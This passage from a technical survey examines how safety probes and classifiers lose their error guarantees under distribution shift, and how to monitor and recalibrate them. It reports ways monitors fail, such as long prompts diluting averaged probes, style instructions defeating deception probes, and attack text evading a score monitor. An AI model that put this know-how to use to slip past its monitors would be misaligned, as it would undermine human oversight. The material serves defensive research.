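The moment bound has an advantage over counting only when the shape of the safe-score distribution changes but its mean and variance don't. Suppose safe scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. Such a change in shape can raise the rate to 15.6%. The moment bound was already 15.6%, so it would still hold, but a 1% limit obtained by counting would not. Most changes that add high scores, such as a new cluster of homework questions, also alter the mean and variance, though.

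A change in the share of unsafe outputs affects the share of flags that are correct, but not the two error rates. The error rates can change when the mix of texts within a class changes. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 0.1% of everyday chat and 18% of chemistry homework, and homework made up 5% of safe outputs. If homework rises to 10%, the false positive rate goes from 1.0% to 1.9%, even though every text still gets the same score.

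### A 1% limit after the scores move

Suppose the safe mean moves a standard deviations towards the threshold, and the standard deviation becomes b times as large. The distance d then shrinks to (d − a)/b, and the moment bound becomes

1 / (1 + ((d − a)/b)²), provided that a is less than d.

If the mean reaches the threshold, the bound is 100%.

The table starts from two thresholds that both give a limit of 1%. The first is 9.95 standard deviations above the safe mean, as the moment bound requires. The second is 2.33 standard deviations above it, which is enough if the scores are normally distributed both before and after the change.

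| Change in safe scores | Moment bound, threshold at 9.95 | Actual rate for normal scores, threshold at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean moves by 0.5 standard deviations | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Mean moves by 1 | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Mean moves by 5 | 3.9% | 99.6% |
| Standard deviation doubles | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Mean moves by 1 and standard deviation doubles | 4.8% | 25.4% |

The first threshold withstands these changes because it is so high. Any other method that set the threshold that high would withstand them equally well and miss just as many unsafe outputs. An operator who expects the mean to move by at most 1 standard deviation can add 1 to either threshold. For normal scores with a constant spread, a threshold of 3.33 then keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%.

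Slow changes can raise the error rate as much as sudden ones. If the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the false positive rate at the second threshold rises to 1.3% after one month and 9.2% after ten.

The moment bound also deteriorates quickly at the distances that real screens achieve. For the probes in Llorente-Saguer's study, the estimated bound was 31% for each error rate. If one class moves 1 standard deviation towards the threshold, its bound rises to 81%. If the scores are normally distributed, the same move raises that class's error rate from about 7% to 31%.

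### New kinds of unsafe output

Suppose a new kind of unsafe output appears, makes up a share p of the unsafe class and scores like safe outputs. The screen misses nearly all of it. If β is the false negative rate for the older kinds, the overall rate becomes approximately

p + (1 − p)β,

which is about p higher than before when β is small. With β at 1% and p at 5%, the screen misses about 6% of unsafe outputs.

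A cautious limit can still hold by luck when the data change. In the running example, the widest-margin threshold of 5.18 guaranteed a miss rate of at most 7.9%. If the scores are normally distributed, the actual rate is only about 0.03%. If a new kind of unsafe output makes up 5% of all unsafe outputs, the rate rises to about 5%, still within the limit. If it makes up 10%, the miss rate exceeds the limit.

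If the new outputs have the same score distribution as safe ones and make up 5% of the unsafe class, they change that class's moments as much as the 5% of wrong labels did in the earlier example. Recalculating the bound from the new moments would give about 22%, which is a valid limit for the new mixture. But an operator who has only the old examples can't calculate it.

Unlike the ciphered answers, a kind of output that doesn't exist yet can't appear in any sample, however large.

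### Updates to the screened model

A probe uses a model's activations, and updating the model can change those activations even if users send the same prompts. A threshold set for the old model may therefore have different error rates on the new one.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version, without changing the probe or the threshold. The study covered 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

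The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases. The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, which raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores were normally distributed with constant spread, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would cause this increase. In another case, updating from one chat version of Mistral-7B to the next reduced the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%.

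AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so it was almost useless as a warning. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can move some prompts across the threshold.

Eight of the ten large increases were in the first group of nine cases, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. The other two were in a group of nine later updates, mostly between chat versions or between stages of training. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

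They also tested whether changes in the mean and standard deviation of the scores explained the changes in the false positive rate. They shifted and stretched the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new mean and standard deviation, without changing the shape of the distribution, and counted how many reached the threshold. This reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, though many of the rates had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had clearly changed, the method succeeded in 17, while shifting the mean alone succeeded in only 9. The method uses scores from after the update, so it doesn't predict the change in advance.

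These results are evidence against relying on the moment bound to protect against model updates. The bound assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, but most of the changes came from those two quantities.

Some updates also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two open models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

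The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for a probe related to refusals. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts detected fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Moving the threshold can't recover this loss, because the comparison already holds the false positive rate at 1%.

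Probes can still work well across larger changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers four model families and two successors of each base model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It reports similar accuracy on both successors but concludes that thresholds need to be recalibrated on each new dataset.

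### A new definition of "unsafe"

An operator can invalidate a guarantee by changing the definition of "unsafe", even if the outputs and their scores stay the same. Suppose a company bans a subject it used to allow, and outputs on that subject are as common as all the older kinds of unsafe output together. If the screen gives them low scores, the false negative rate rises to at least about 50% on the day the rule takes effect. This is the case p = 1/2 in the formula for new kinds of output.

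Relaxing a rule can raise the false positive rate instead. If the company permits a subject that makes up 0.5% of its traffic, and the screen still flags all of it, the rate rises by about 0.5 percentage points. A monitor that tracks only the scores can't detect either change.

Definitions change between versions of real screens. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Meta's Llama Guard out of their main comparison because its hazard categories had changed along with the model.

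### Longer prompts

The length of a text can change its score even when the harmful part stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on long ones made by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

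The table shows five of their probes. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens and calculates the weights from the activations. The "windowed" version does this over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result.

| Probe | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
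| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses more attacks when a short request is placed in a long prompt. If the request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about 0.1% of the average, so the mean score of the attacks falls almost to that of harmless prompts. A probe that uses the highest running average avoids this problem, but the extra tokens cause more false alarms.

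Kramár and colleagues largely repaired both problems, either by training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much, or by changing how the probe combines tokens. The repairs worked because the researchers knew which change in the data to prepare for. A limit on the error rate obtained from short prompts would have held for short prompts, but it would not have shown an operator that the first probe misses nearly every long attack.

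The effect on a real product also depends on how common long attacks are. If they made up 1% of all attacks, the first probe's overall miss rate would rise by less than 1 percentage point.

### Other domains and styles

Some probes are meant to detect deception rather than harmful content. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained such probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using answers from models instructed to be honest or to deceive. The three datasets covered factual questions, role play and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

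On new examples from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. On the other two datasets, it ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. At 0.147, a deceptive answer scores lower than an honest one about 85% of the time. If the scores for both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the mean for deceptive answers would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for honest ones. The probe would then flag a larger share of honest answers than of deceptive ones at every threshold.

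Changing the style of the models' answers also had a large effect. Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, in formal academic language or in one of six other styles. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.993 without these instructions to an average of 0.485 across the eight styles, which is no better than guessing.

Kumar blames the narrow training data, because adding four of the styles to the training set gave an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. That conclusion is probably too strong, since the second experiment also used activations from a different layer of the model, where a probe trained without any styles already averaged about 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer.

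These probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, since they performed about as well when a model was told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. Kumar reports AUROC rather than error rates at a fixed threshold, so the results show that the ranking fails but not how far a particular error limit would be exceeded.

The activations can retain useful information even when a probe stops working. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on three deception datasets they were not trained on. When restricted to a few selected directions in which the training activations vary, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the new data. An operator would still have to choose the right directions before the data changed.

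### Missing keywords

A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts by their vocabulary, and it then fails when the vocabulary changes. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports that removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. In a small pilot, training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent made probes more robust.

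In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in probes that were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that the probes' high accuracy there didn't require understanding harm.

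The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy in the cases tested rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process.

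Llorente-Saguer's probes did much better on unfamiliar collections, with an average AUROC of about 0.96. The difference may come partly from the training data and partly from the measure. Wang and colleagues counted correct classifications at a fixed threshold, and harmful prompts can all fall below it while still scoring higher than most harmless ones. A detection rate of 0% therefore doesn't prove that a classifier ranks prompts poorly, though an operator who keeps the old threshold will still miss the harmful ones.

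### People who respond to the screen

People who choose their inputs in response to a screen can learn from what it blocked and reuse what it passed. This makes missed outputs more common within the unsafe class, so the false negative rate rises even though the screen hasn't changed. A limit from random examples therefore covers only people who don't adapt. Even a low, fixed miss rate gives limited protection against repeated attempts. At a miss rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts produce at least one miss with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, though real attempts are rarely independent.

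### Why past data can't guarantee the future

Suppose a method uses past data to decide whether to claim that a screen will miss at most 1% of unsafe outputs tomorrow. Consider two cases in which the data follow the same distribution until midnight. In the first, the distribution stays the same after midnight. In the second, every unsafe output after midnight scores just below the threshold, so the screen misses all of them.

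The past looks the same in both worlds, so the method makes its statement equally often in each. The statement is always false in the second world. A method that must be wrong at most 5% of the time in every possible world can therefore make the statement at most 5% of the time, even in the first world, where nothing changes.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the two worlds can have identical past data, however much is collected. The argument also applies to moments, counts and any other summary of past data. A screen that flags everything is an exception, because it can't miss an unsafe output in any world.

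Every useful guarantee about the future therefore needs an assumption that limits change. Hinder and colleagues describe the usual form of such guarantees:

future error ≤ past error + discrepancy.

The discrepancy is the largest difference in error between the two periods for any classifier under consideration. It depends on future data, so the operator has to assume a limit on it. For example, if the probability of any set of safe outputs changes by at most 2 percentage points, a false positive rate of at most 1% today will be at most 3% tomorrow.

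Hinder and colleagues note that this kind of bound covers the worst possible outcome, which is unlikely in practice. The discrepancy can be large even when the change in the data doesn't affect the best boundary between the classes, so the bound may be much too cautious.

With the moment bound, the operator can instead assume a limit on how much the mean and standard deviation change. For example, if the mean moves by up to 1 standard deviation and the standard deviation grows by up to 20%, the limit on the false positive rate at a threshold of 9.95 rises from 1% to 1.8%.

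Past changes can help an operator choose these allowances only if future changes are no larger. In Shire and Kim's tests on the open model OLMo-2, the false positive rate rose almost sixfold at one stage of training, which also changed the prompt format. It then rose by only about 5% of its previous value at each of the next two stages.

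## Keeping a guarantee while the data change

Past data alone can't guarantee future error rates, so every method for keeping a guarantee needs either an assumption about how much the data can change or information from after the change. Some methods also replace the original guarantee with a weaker one.

### Allowing for change in advance

The simplest repair is to enlarge the ambiguity set before deployment. Suppose the operator assumes that the mean of a class's scores will move towards the threshold by at most m of its original standard deviations, and that the standard deviation will grow by at most a factor r. As shown earlier, the distance d between the mean and the threshold can then shrink to (d − m)/r. Setting this equal to the required distance κ(e) and solving for d gives

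d = r κ(e) + m.

For a limit of 1% with r = 1.2 and m = 1, the distance is 1.2 × 9.95 + 1, or 12.9 standard deviations. The limit holds for every distribution whose mean and standard deviation stay within the allowances, and the operator needs no labels after deployment. The table gives the distance for other limits with the same allowances. The normal columns are for scores that are normally distributed both before and after the change.

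| Error limit | Any distribution, no change | Any distribution, with allowances | Normal, no change | Normal, with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 6.23 | 1.64 | 2.97 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 12.9 | 2.33 | 3.79 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 38.9 | 3.09 | 4.71 |

With several measurements, the condition on the safe class becomes

t − θᵀμ₀ ≥ (r κ(e₀) + m) √(θᵀΣ₀θ).

The guarantee covers every new mean within Mahalanobis distance m of the old one, and every new covariance that raises the variance in any direction by a factor of at most r². The problem stays convex because only the number in front of the square root changes. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the minimax probability machine with means and covariances in an uncertainty set. Lanckriet and colleagues used the same method for estimation error. An operator who estimates the mean and covariance from a sample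 has to allow for both estimation error and drift.

These allowances can use up the gap between the classes. In the running example, the means are 12 units apart, and limits of 5% on false positives and 10% on misses require 10.36 units. With m = 1 and r = 1.2 for both classes, the limits would require 15.4 units, so no threshold meets both limits. The spare 1.64 units allow each mean to move by 0.55 of its own standard deviations, or each spread to grow by 16%, but not both.

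The operator also has to justify the values of m and r. The company makes some changes itself, such as a model update or a new prompt format. It can test the screen on the new version before release, so it doesn't have to predict how large these changes will be.

Changes in what users do are harder to limit. The operator could estimate a limit from past changes, but would need a long record of them. If monthly changes were exchangeable, next month's would be larger than each of the last 12 with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. Reducing this to 1% would take a record of 99 monthly changes. Attackers also have a reason to make next month unlike the previous ones. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) calls the need for a known limit on drift "often unrealistic".

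### Re-estimating on recent data

The allowances only have to cover the time until the operator next re-estimates. If the mean moves by at most 0.1 standard deviations a month, m = 1 lasts ten months. An operator who re-estimates every month can use a much smaller m.

But re-estimation has its own trade-off. The newest examples are few, and older ones may be out of date. Suppose the operator uses the latest n examples. Mazzetto and Upfal divide the resulting error into a statistical part, which shrinks as n grows, and a drift part, which grows with n. Apart from constant factors,

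error ≤ √(V/n) + gn.

Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and g is the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives √V/(2n^(3/2)) = g, so the best window is

n = (V/(4g²))^(1/3).

At this length, the statistical error is twice the drift error, and the total is about 1.9 (Vg)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, drift that is a thousand times slower makes the error only ten times smaller. According to Mazzetto and Upfal, earlier researchers showed that no method given only g can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

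The same formula applies to the mean of one fixed score, with V = 1 and errors measured in standard deviations. Suppose each class mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations a month, and the operator labels 100 unsafe outputs and 10,000 safe ones a month. For the unsafe class, g is 0.001 and the best window is 63 examples, or about 19 days. The typical error in the mean is about 0.19 standard deviations. For the safe class, the best window is about 1,360 examples, or four days, and the error is 0.04.

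Sixty-three unsafe examples are too few to certify a low miss rate. Even if the screen caught all of them, the exact binomial upper limit at 95% confidence would be 4.6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 299 examples with no misses, which would take three months to collect. That limit would apply to the average miss rate over those three months, and the current rate could be higher.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses the window without knowing g. It starts with only the latest example. At each step, it compares the current window of n examples with the latest 2n. For a fixed screen, it compares the error rates in the two windows. If the difference is small relative to the statistical error, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. For a family of classifiers, it has to find the largest such difference for any member, which can take a lot of computing.

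If the examples are independent, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best window's, with a chosen confidence. The algorithm can also do better than a window based on the correct value of g. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so the distribution changes at every step but stays close to the current one. The adaptive algorithm can therefore use nearly all of the data, while a window based on g discards most of it.

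However, an operator can't turn this guarantee into a stated error limit. The constant in the proof is about 21, and the bound includes the drift error, which nobody can observe. The guarantee also applies to the distribution of the latest example, so extending it to future outputs requires an assumption about drift.

### Tracking each average separately

A window treats every feature alike, though some may change quickly and others hardly at all. *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2022) therefore adapts minimax risk classifiers to changing data by tracking the average of each feature separately. Minimax risk classifiers limit the overall error for every distribution whose feature averages lie within given margins.

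After each prediction, the algorithm receives the true label and updates the classifier in four steps:

1. It re-estimates how common each class is from the most recent labels (200 in the experiments).
2. It updates the average of every feature for the class of the new example.
3. It recalculates the margin of error around each average.
4. It finds the classifier with the smallest worst-case error within those margins, starting from the previous classifier to save time.

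The second step uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. In its simplest form,

new average = old average + k × (observed value − old average), where k = P/(P + R).

P is the estimated variance of the error in the old average, and R is the variance of a single observation. If R is 1 and the true average typically moves by 0.1 between examples, k settles at about 9.5%. If it typically moves by 0.01, k settles at about 1%, so the filter in effect averages over many more examples. More complex versions also track how fast each average is moving and whether it is speeding up. In a test on artificial data, these versions could do better overall but did worse at the start.

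The fourth step also produces a number Bₜ, the worst-case error within the current margins. The classifier's true error at time t is at most Bₜ + aₜ. The extra term aₜ is zero if every true average lies within its margin. If not, it is the largest overshoot multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes in T predictions is at most

ΣBₜ + Σaₜ + √(2T ln(1/δ)).

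At 95% confidence, the last term adds 2.4 percentage points to the average error over 10,000 predictions. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 6 million labelled outputs.

The operator can compute Bₜ but not aₜ, which depends on the true averages. Each margin is only about one standard error, so if the errors are normally distributed, each error has roughly a 32% chance of exceeding its margin. Because the experiments on real data used hundreds of features, some averages will almost certainly lie outside their margins, and Bₜ is an approximate limit in practice.

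It was a good approximation in the experiments. Álvarez and colleagues used artificial data with two normally distributed classes whose means moved around a circle, where they could calculate the true error at every step. They report that Bₜ gave a tight upper limit on that error. They also compared the method with ten others on 12 standard data sets. The version that always picks the most likely label had the best average rank, 1.5, and the best of the other ten had 4.8. The table gives error rates for four of the data sets. "Shared gain" is a simplified version that uses the same k for every feature.

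| Data set | Adaptive classifier (%) | Shared gain (%) | Best of the ten others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 33.9 | 48.4 | 34.6 |
| Electricity prices | 33.9 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Flight delays | 39.4 | 44.5 | 37.8 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Tracking the features separately helps, but most of these error rates are far too high for a screen. The fraud result looks better only because fraud is rare. Like other limits on overall error, the guarantee is of little use when unsafe outputs are rare. The guarantee also applies directly only to a version that sometimes picks labels at random. The version in the table is guaranteed only to have at most twice that version's error.

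The method also requires a label for each output before the next one arrives, which few operators can provide. They could still use the filter on its own to track the average score and the average squared score for each class. These averages give an up-to-date mean and variance, which operators can use in the moment bound with an allowance for tracking error.

### Reweighting old examples

Weighted conformal methods reuse the old labels and need only unlabelled recent outputs. They weight each held-out example by its density ratio, which is the current frequency of such outputs divided by their frequency when the operator collected the examples.

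In the earlier example, where chemistry homework rises from 5% to 10% of safe outputs, each homework example gets a weight of 2 and each chat example a weight of 90/95, or 0.95. The weighted false positive rate on the old examples then matches the new rate of 1.9%. The operator can raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back within the limit.

The right weights restore the average guarantee of ordinary conformal methods. This assumes that only the mix of texts has changed, so any given text still has the same score and label. It also assumes that every kind of output in today's traffic appears among the old examples, since no weight can make up for a missing kind.

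Large weights also reduce the effective number of examples, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. If homework grew to half of all safe outputs, 50 homework examples among 1,000 would carry half the total weight, and the effective number would fall to 190.

The method suits limits on false positives because nearly all recent traffic is safe and can stand in for the safe class. A limit on misses requires the density ratios of unsafe outputs, and to estimate those the operator would have to find recent unsafe outputs, which again takes labelling.

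### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

Adaptive conformal methods correct the threshold as mistakes are discovered, and they require no assumptions about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès introduced the approach in 2021 with a rule that adjusts the permitted error level. Adjusting the threshold directly is easier to analyse.

Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the target false positive rate is e. The operator chooses a small positive step size η. After each safe output, the operator raises the threshold by η(1 − e) if the screen flagged it and lowers the threshold by ηe if the screen passed it. If the screen flags F of the first T safe outputs, the net change in the threshold is η(F − eT).

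The threshold can't move far in either direction. Above 1 the screen flags nothing, so the threshold falls, and at 0 or below it flags everything, so the threshold rises. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, which gives

|F/T − e| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT).

With η = 0.01, the false positive rate over 10,000 safe outputs is within about 1 percentage point of the target, and over a million it is within 0.01 points. A larger η brings the rate close to the target sooner but makes the threshold jump more after each false alarm.

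This result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every output. It is compatible with the two-worlds argument because it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular day. A screen can do badly for a week and make up for it later. That may be acceptable for false alarms, but being more cautious later doesn't undo the release of a weapon recipe that the screen has already passed.

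The two error rates also take different amounts of labelling to control. To control false positives, reviewers need to check only the flagged outputs, because the operator can treat the rest as safe with little error. To control misses, someone has to find the unsafe outputs that the screen passed.

### Tests that raise an alarm

An operator can leave the screen alone and watch for signs of harm instead of adjusting it all the time. But repeating an ordinary statistical test causes too many false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent.

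*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that an operator can check after every label. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper confidence limit on the screen's error rate. During deployment, the test repeatedly computes a lower confidence limit on the average error rate so far, and all these lower limits are correct at once with a stated probability. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however long the test runs. The labels can arrive late, and the operator doesn't need one for every output.

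A test can run indefinitely with a limited chance of a false alarm, as a simple bet shows. Suppose the operator accepts a miss rate of 1% and fears a rise to 5%. The operator starts with 1 unit of play money and multiplies the total by 5 for each labelled unsafe output that the screen misses, and by 0.95/0.99 for each one it catches. At a miss rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1/20.

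If the miss rate has risen to 5%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 73 unsafe outputs. If it has risen to only 2%, this takes about 765, even with a bet designed for that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that its method's expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error. Even the rise to 5% can take a long time to detect when unsafe outputs are rare. If 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 73 unsafe ones by random sampling means labelling about 730,000 outputs.

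Averaging over the whole deployment adds to the delay. If a screen has an error rate of 1% for 10,000 outputs and then 5%, the average since the start passes 2% only after another 3,333 outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors this average. To reduce the delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur by chance, so the usual measure is the average time until the first one.

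In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on conformal p-values instead of mistakes. The p-value of a new example is the share of examples that look more unusual than it, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no bet on it makes money on average. One of their bets multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which makes money when unusual examples become common. If the alarm goes off when the money reaches 100 times the starting amount, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

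Tests of this kind normally react to any change in the data, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the old examples to match mild changes in the inputs. They give the example of a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. An influx of young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, shouldn't cause an alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should.

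A second test that uses only the inputs helps find the cause of an alarm. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. For a screen, the cause could be a new definition of "unsafe". The weighted test's limit on false alarms depends on the weights and on an assumption that early versions of the paper left out. Prinster and colleagues have since added the assumption and say that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

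### What to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't restore the guarantee. If misses have increased, the operator can immediately lower the threshold or send more outputs to review, though this means more false positives or more work. If a model update caused the problem, the company can return to the previous version. The operator needs labelled examples from after the change before stating a new limit.

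These tests limit false alarms, but not how long a real problem can go unnoticed. Every unsafe output that the screen passes between the change and the alarm has already reached a user.

### A test on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a label-free monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers based on the language model DeBERTa. The study is a single-author preprint, and the changes in the data are artificial.

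The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a change, so the false alarm rate is measured but not guaranteed. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

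In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. Every other run had a false alarm, either before the change or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts.

Real drift would be much harder to detect. The prompts were harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so the monitor mainly detected a rise in the share of harmful prompts. That share doesn't affect either error rate, and in real traffic it wouldn't jump from zero to nearly 100%. When Leong simulated a constant mixture, the monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the prompts were shifted, and the delay was 365 prompts.

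The monitor also did poorly against successful attacks. Leong used 22 prompts with added text that made the main DeBERTa classifier score them as safe, though shortening the prompts removed that text from four of them. The monitor on that classifier's scores missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack gets an ordinary safe score, so the scores alone provide little evidence of it.

The same classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five kinds of source, including code and creative writing. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%.

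After an alarm, Leong reweighted the old examples with an approximate version of weighted conformal prediction, but this failed for three of the four classifiers. Leong estimated the density ratios by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using the 768 to 4,096 numbers each classifier uses to represent a prompt. With so many numbers and only 300 old examples, the model separated old from new perfectly. Every old example therefore got the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as no reweighting.

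Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers helped on the one kind of change Leong tested. The method aims to give each prompt a set of possible labels that contains the true one 90% of the time. For Llama Guard, the share of sets that did so rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more than the mix of inputs had changed. The theory doesn't guarantee the same improvement on other data.

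### The methods compared

| Method | Labels needed after deployment | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ambiguity set | None | Mean and spread stay within the allowances m and r | Limit on each class's error rate, for any shape of distribution |
| Fixed window of recent data | Recent examples of each class | Independent examples and a known limit on drift per example | Estimation error of order (Vg)^(1/3) |
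| Adaptive window (Mazzetto and Upfal) | Recent examples of each class | Independent examples | Error within a constant factor of the best window's |
| Adaptive minimax risk classifier (Álvarez and colleagues) | One after every output | Margins contain the true feature averages | Computable limit on the overall error |
| Weighted conformal | None for false positives, recent unsafe outputs for misses | Only the mix of inputs changes, and the density ratios are correct | Limit on a class's error rate, on average |
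| Adaptive conformal | Flagged outputs for false positives, all unsafe outputs for misses | Correct labels | Long-run average close to the target |
| Sequential error test (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Some, possibly late | Independent examples | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most δ |
| Weighted conformal test (Prinster and colleagues) | Labels for the main test, none for the input test | The weights correctly describe harmless changes | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most 1/c, for an alarm at c units |
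| Score monitor (Leong) | None | Reference scores represent normal traffic | None, only measured rates |
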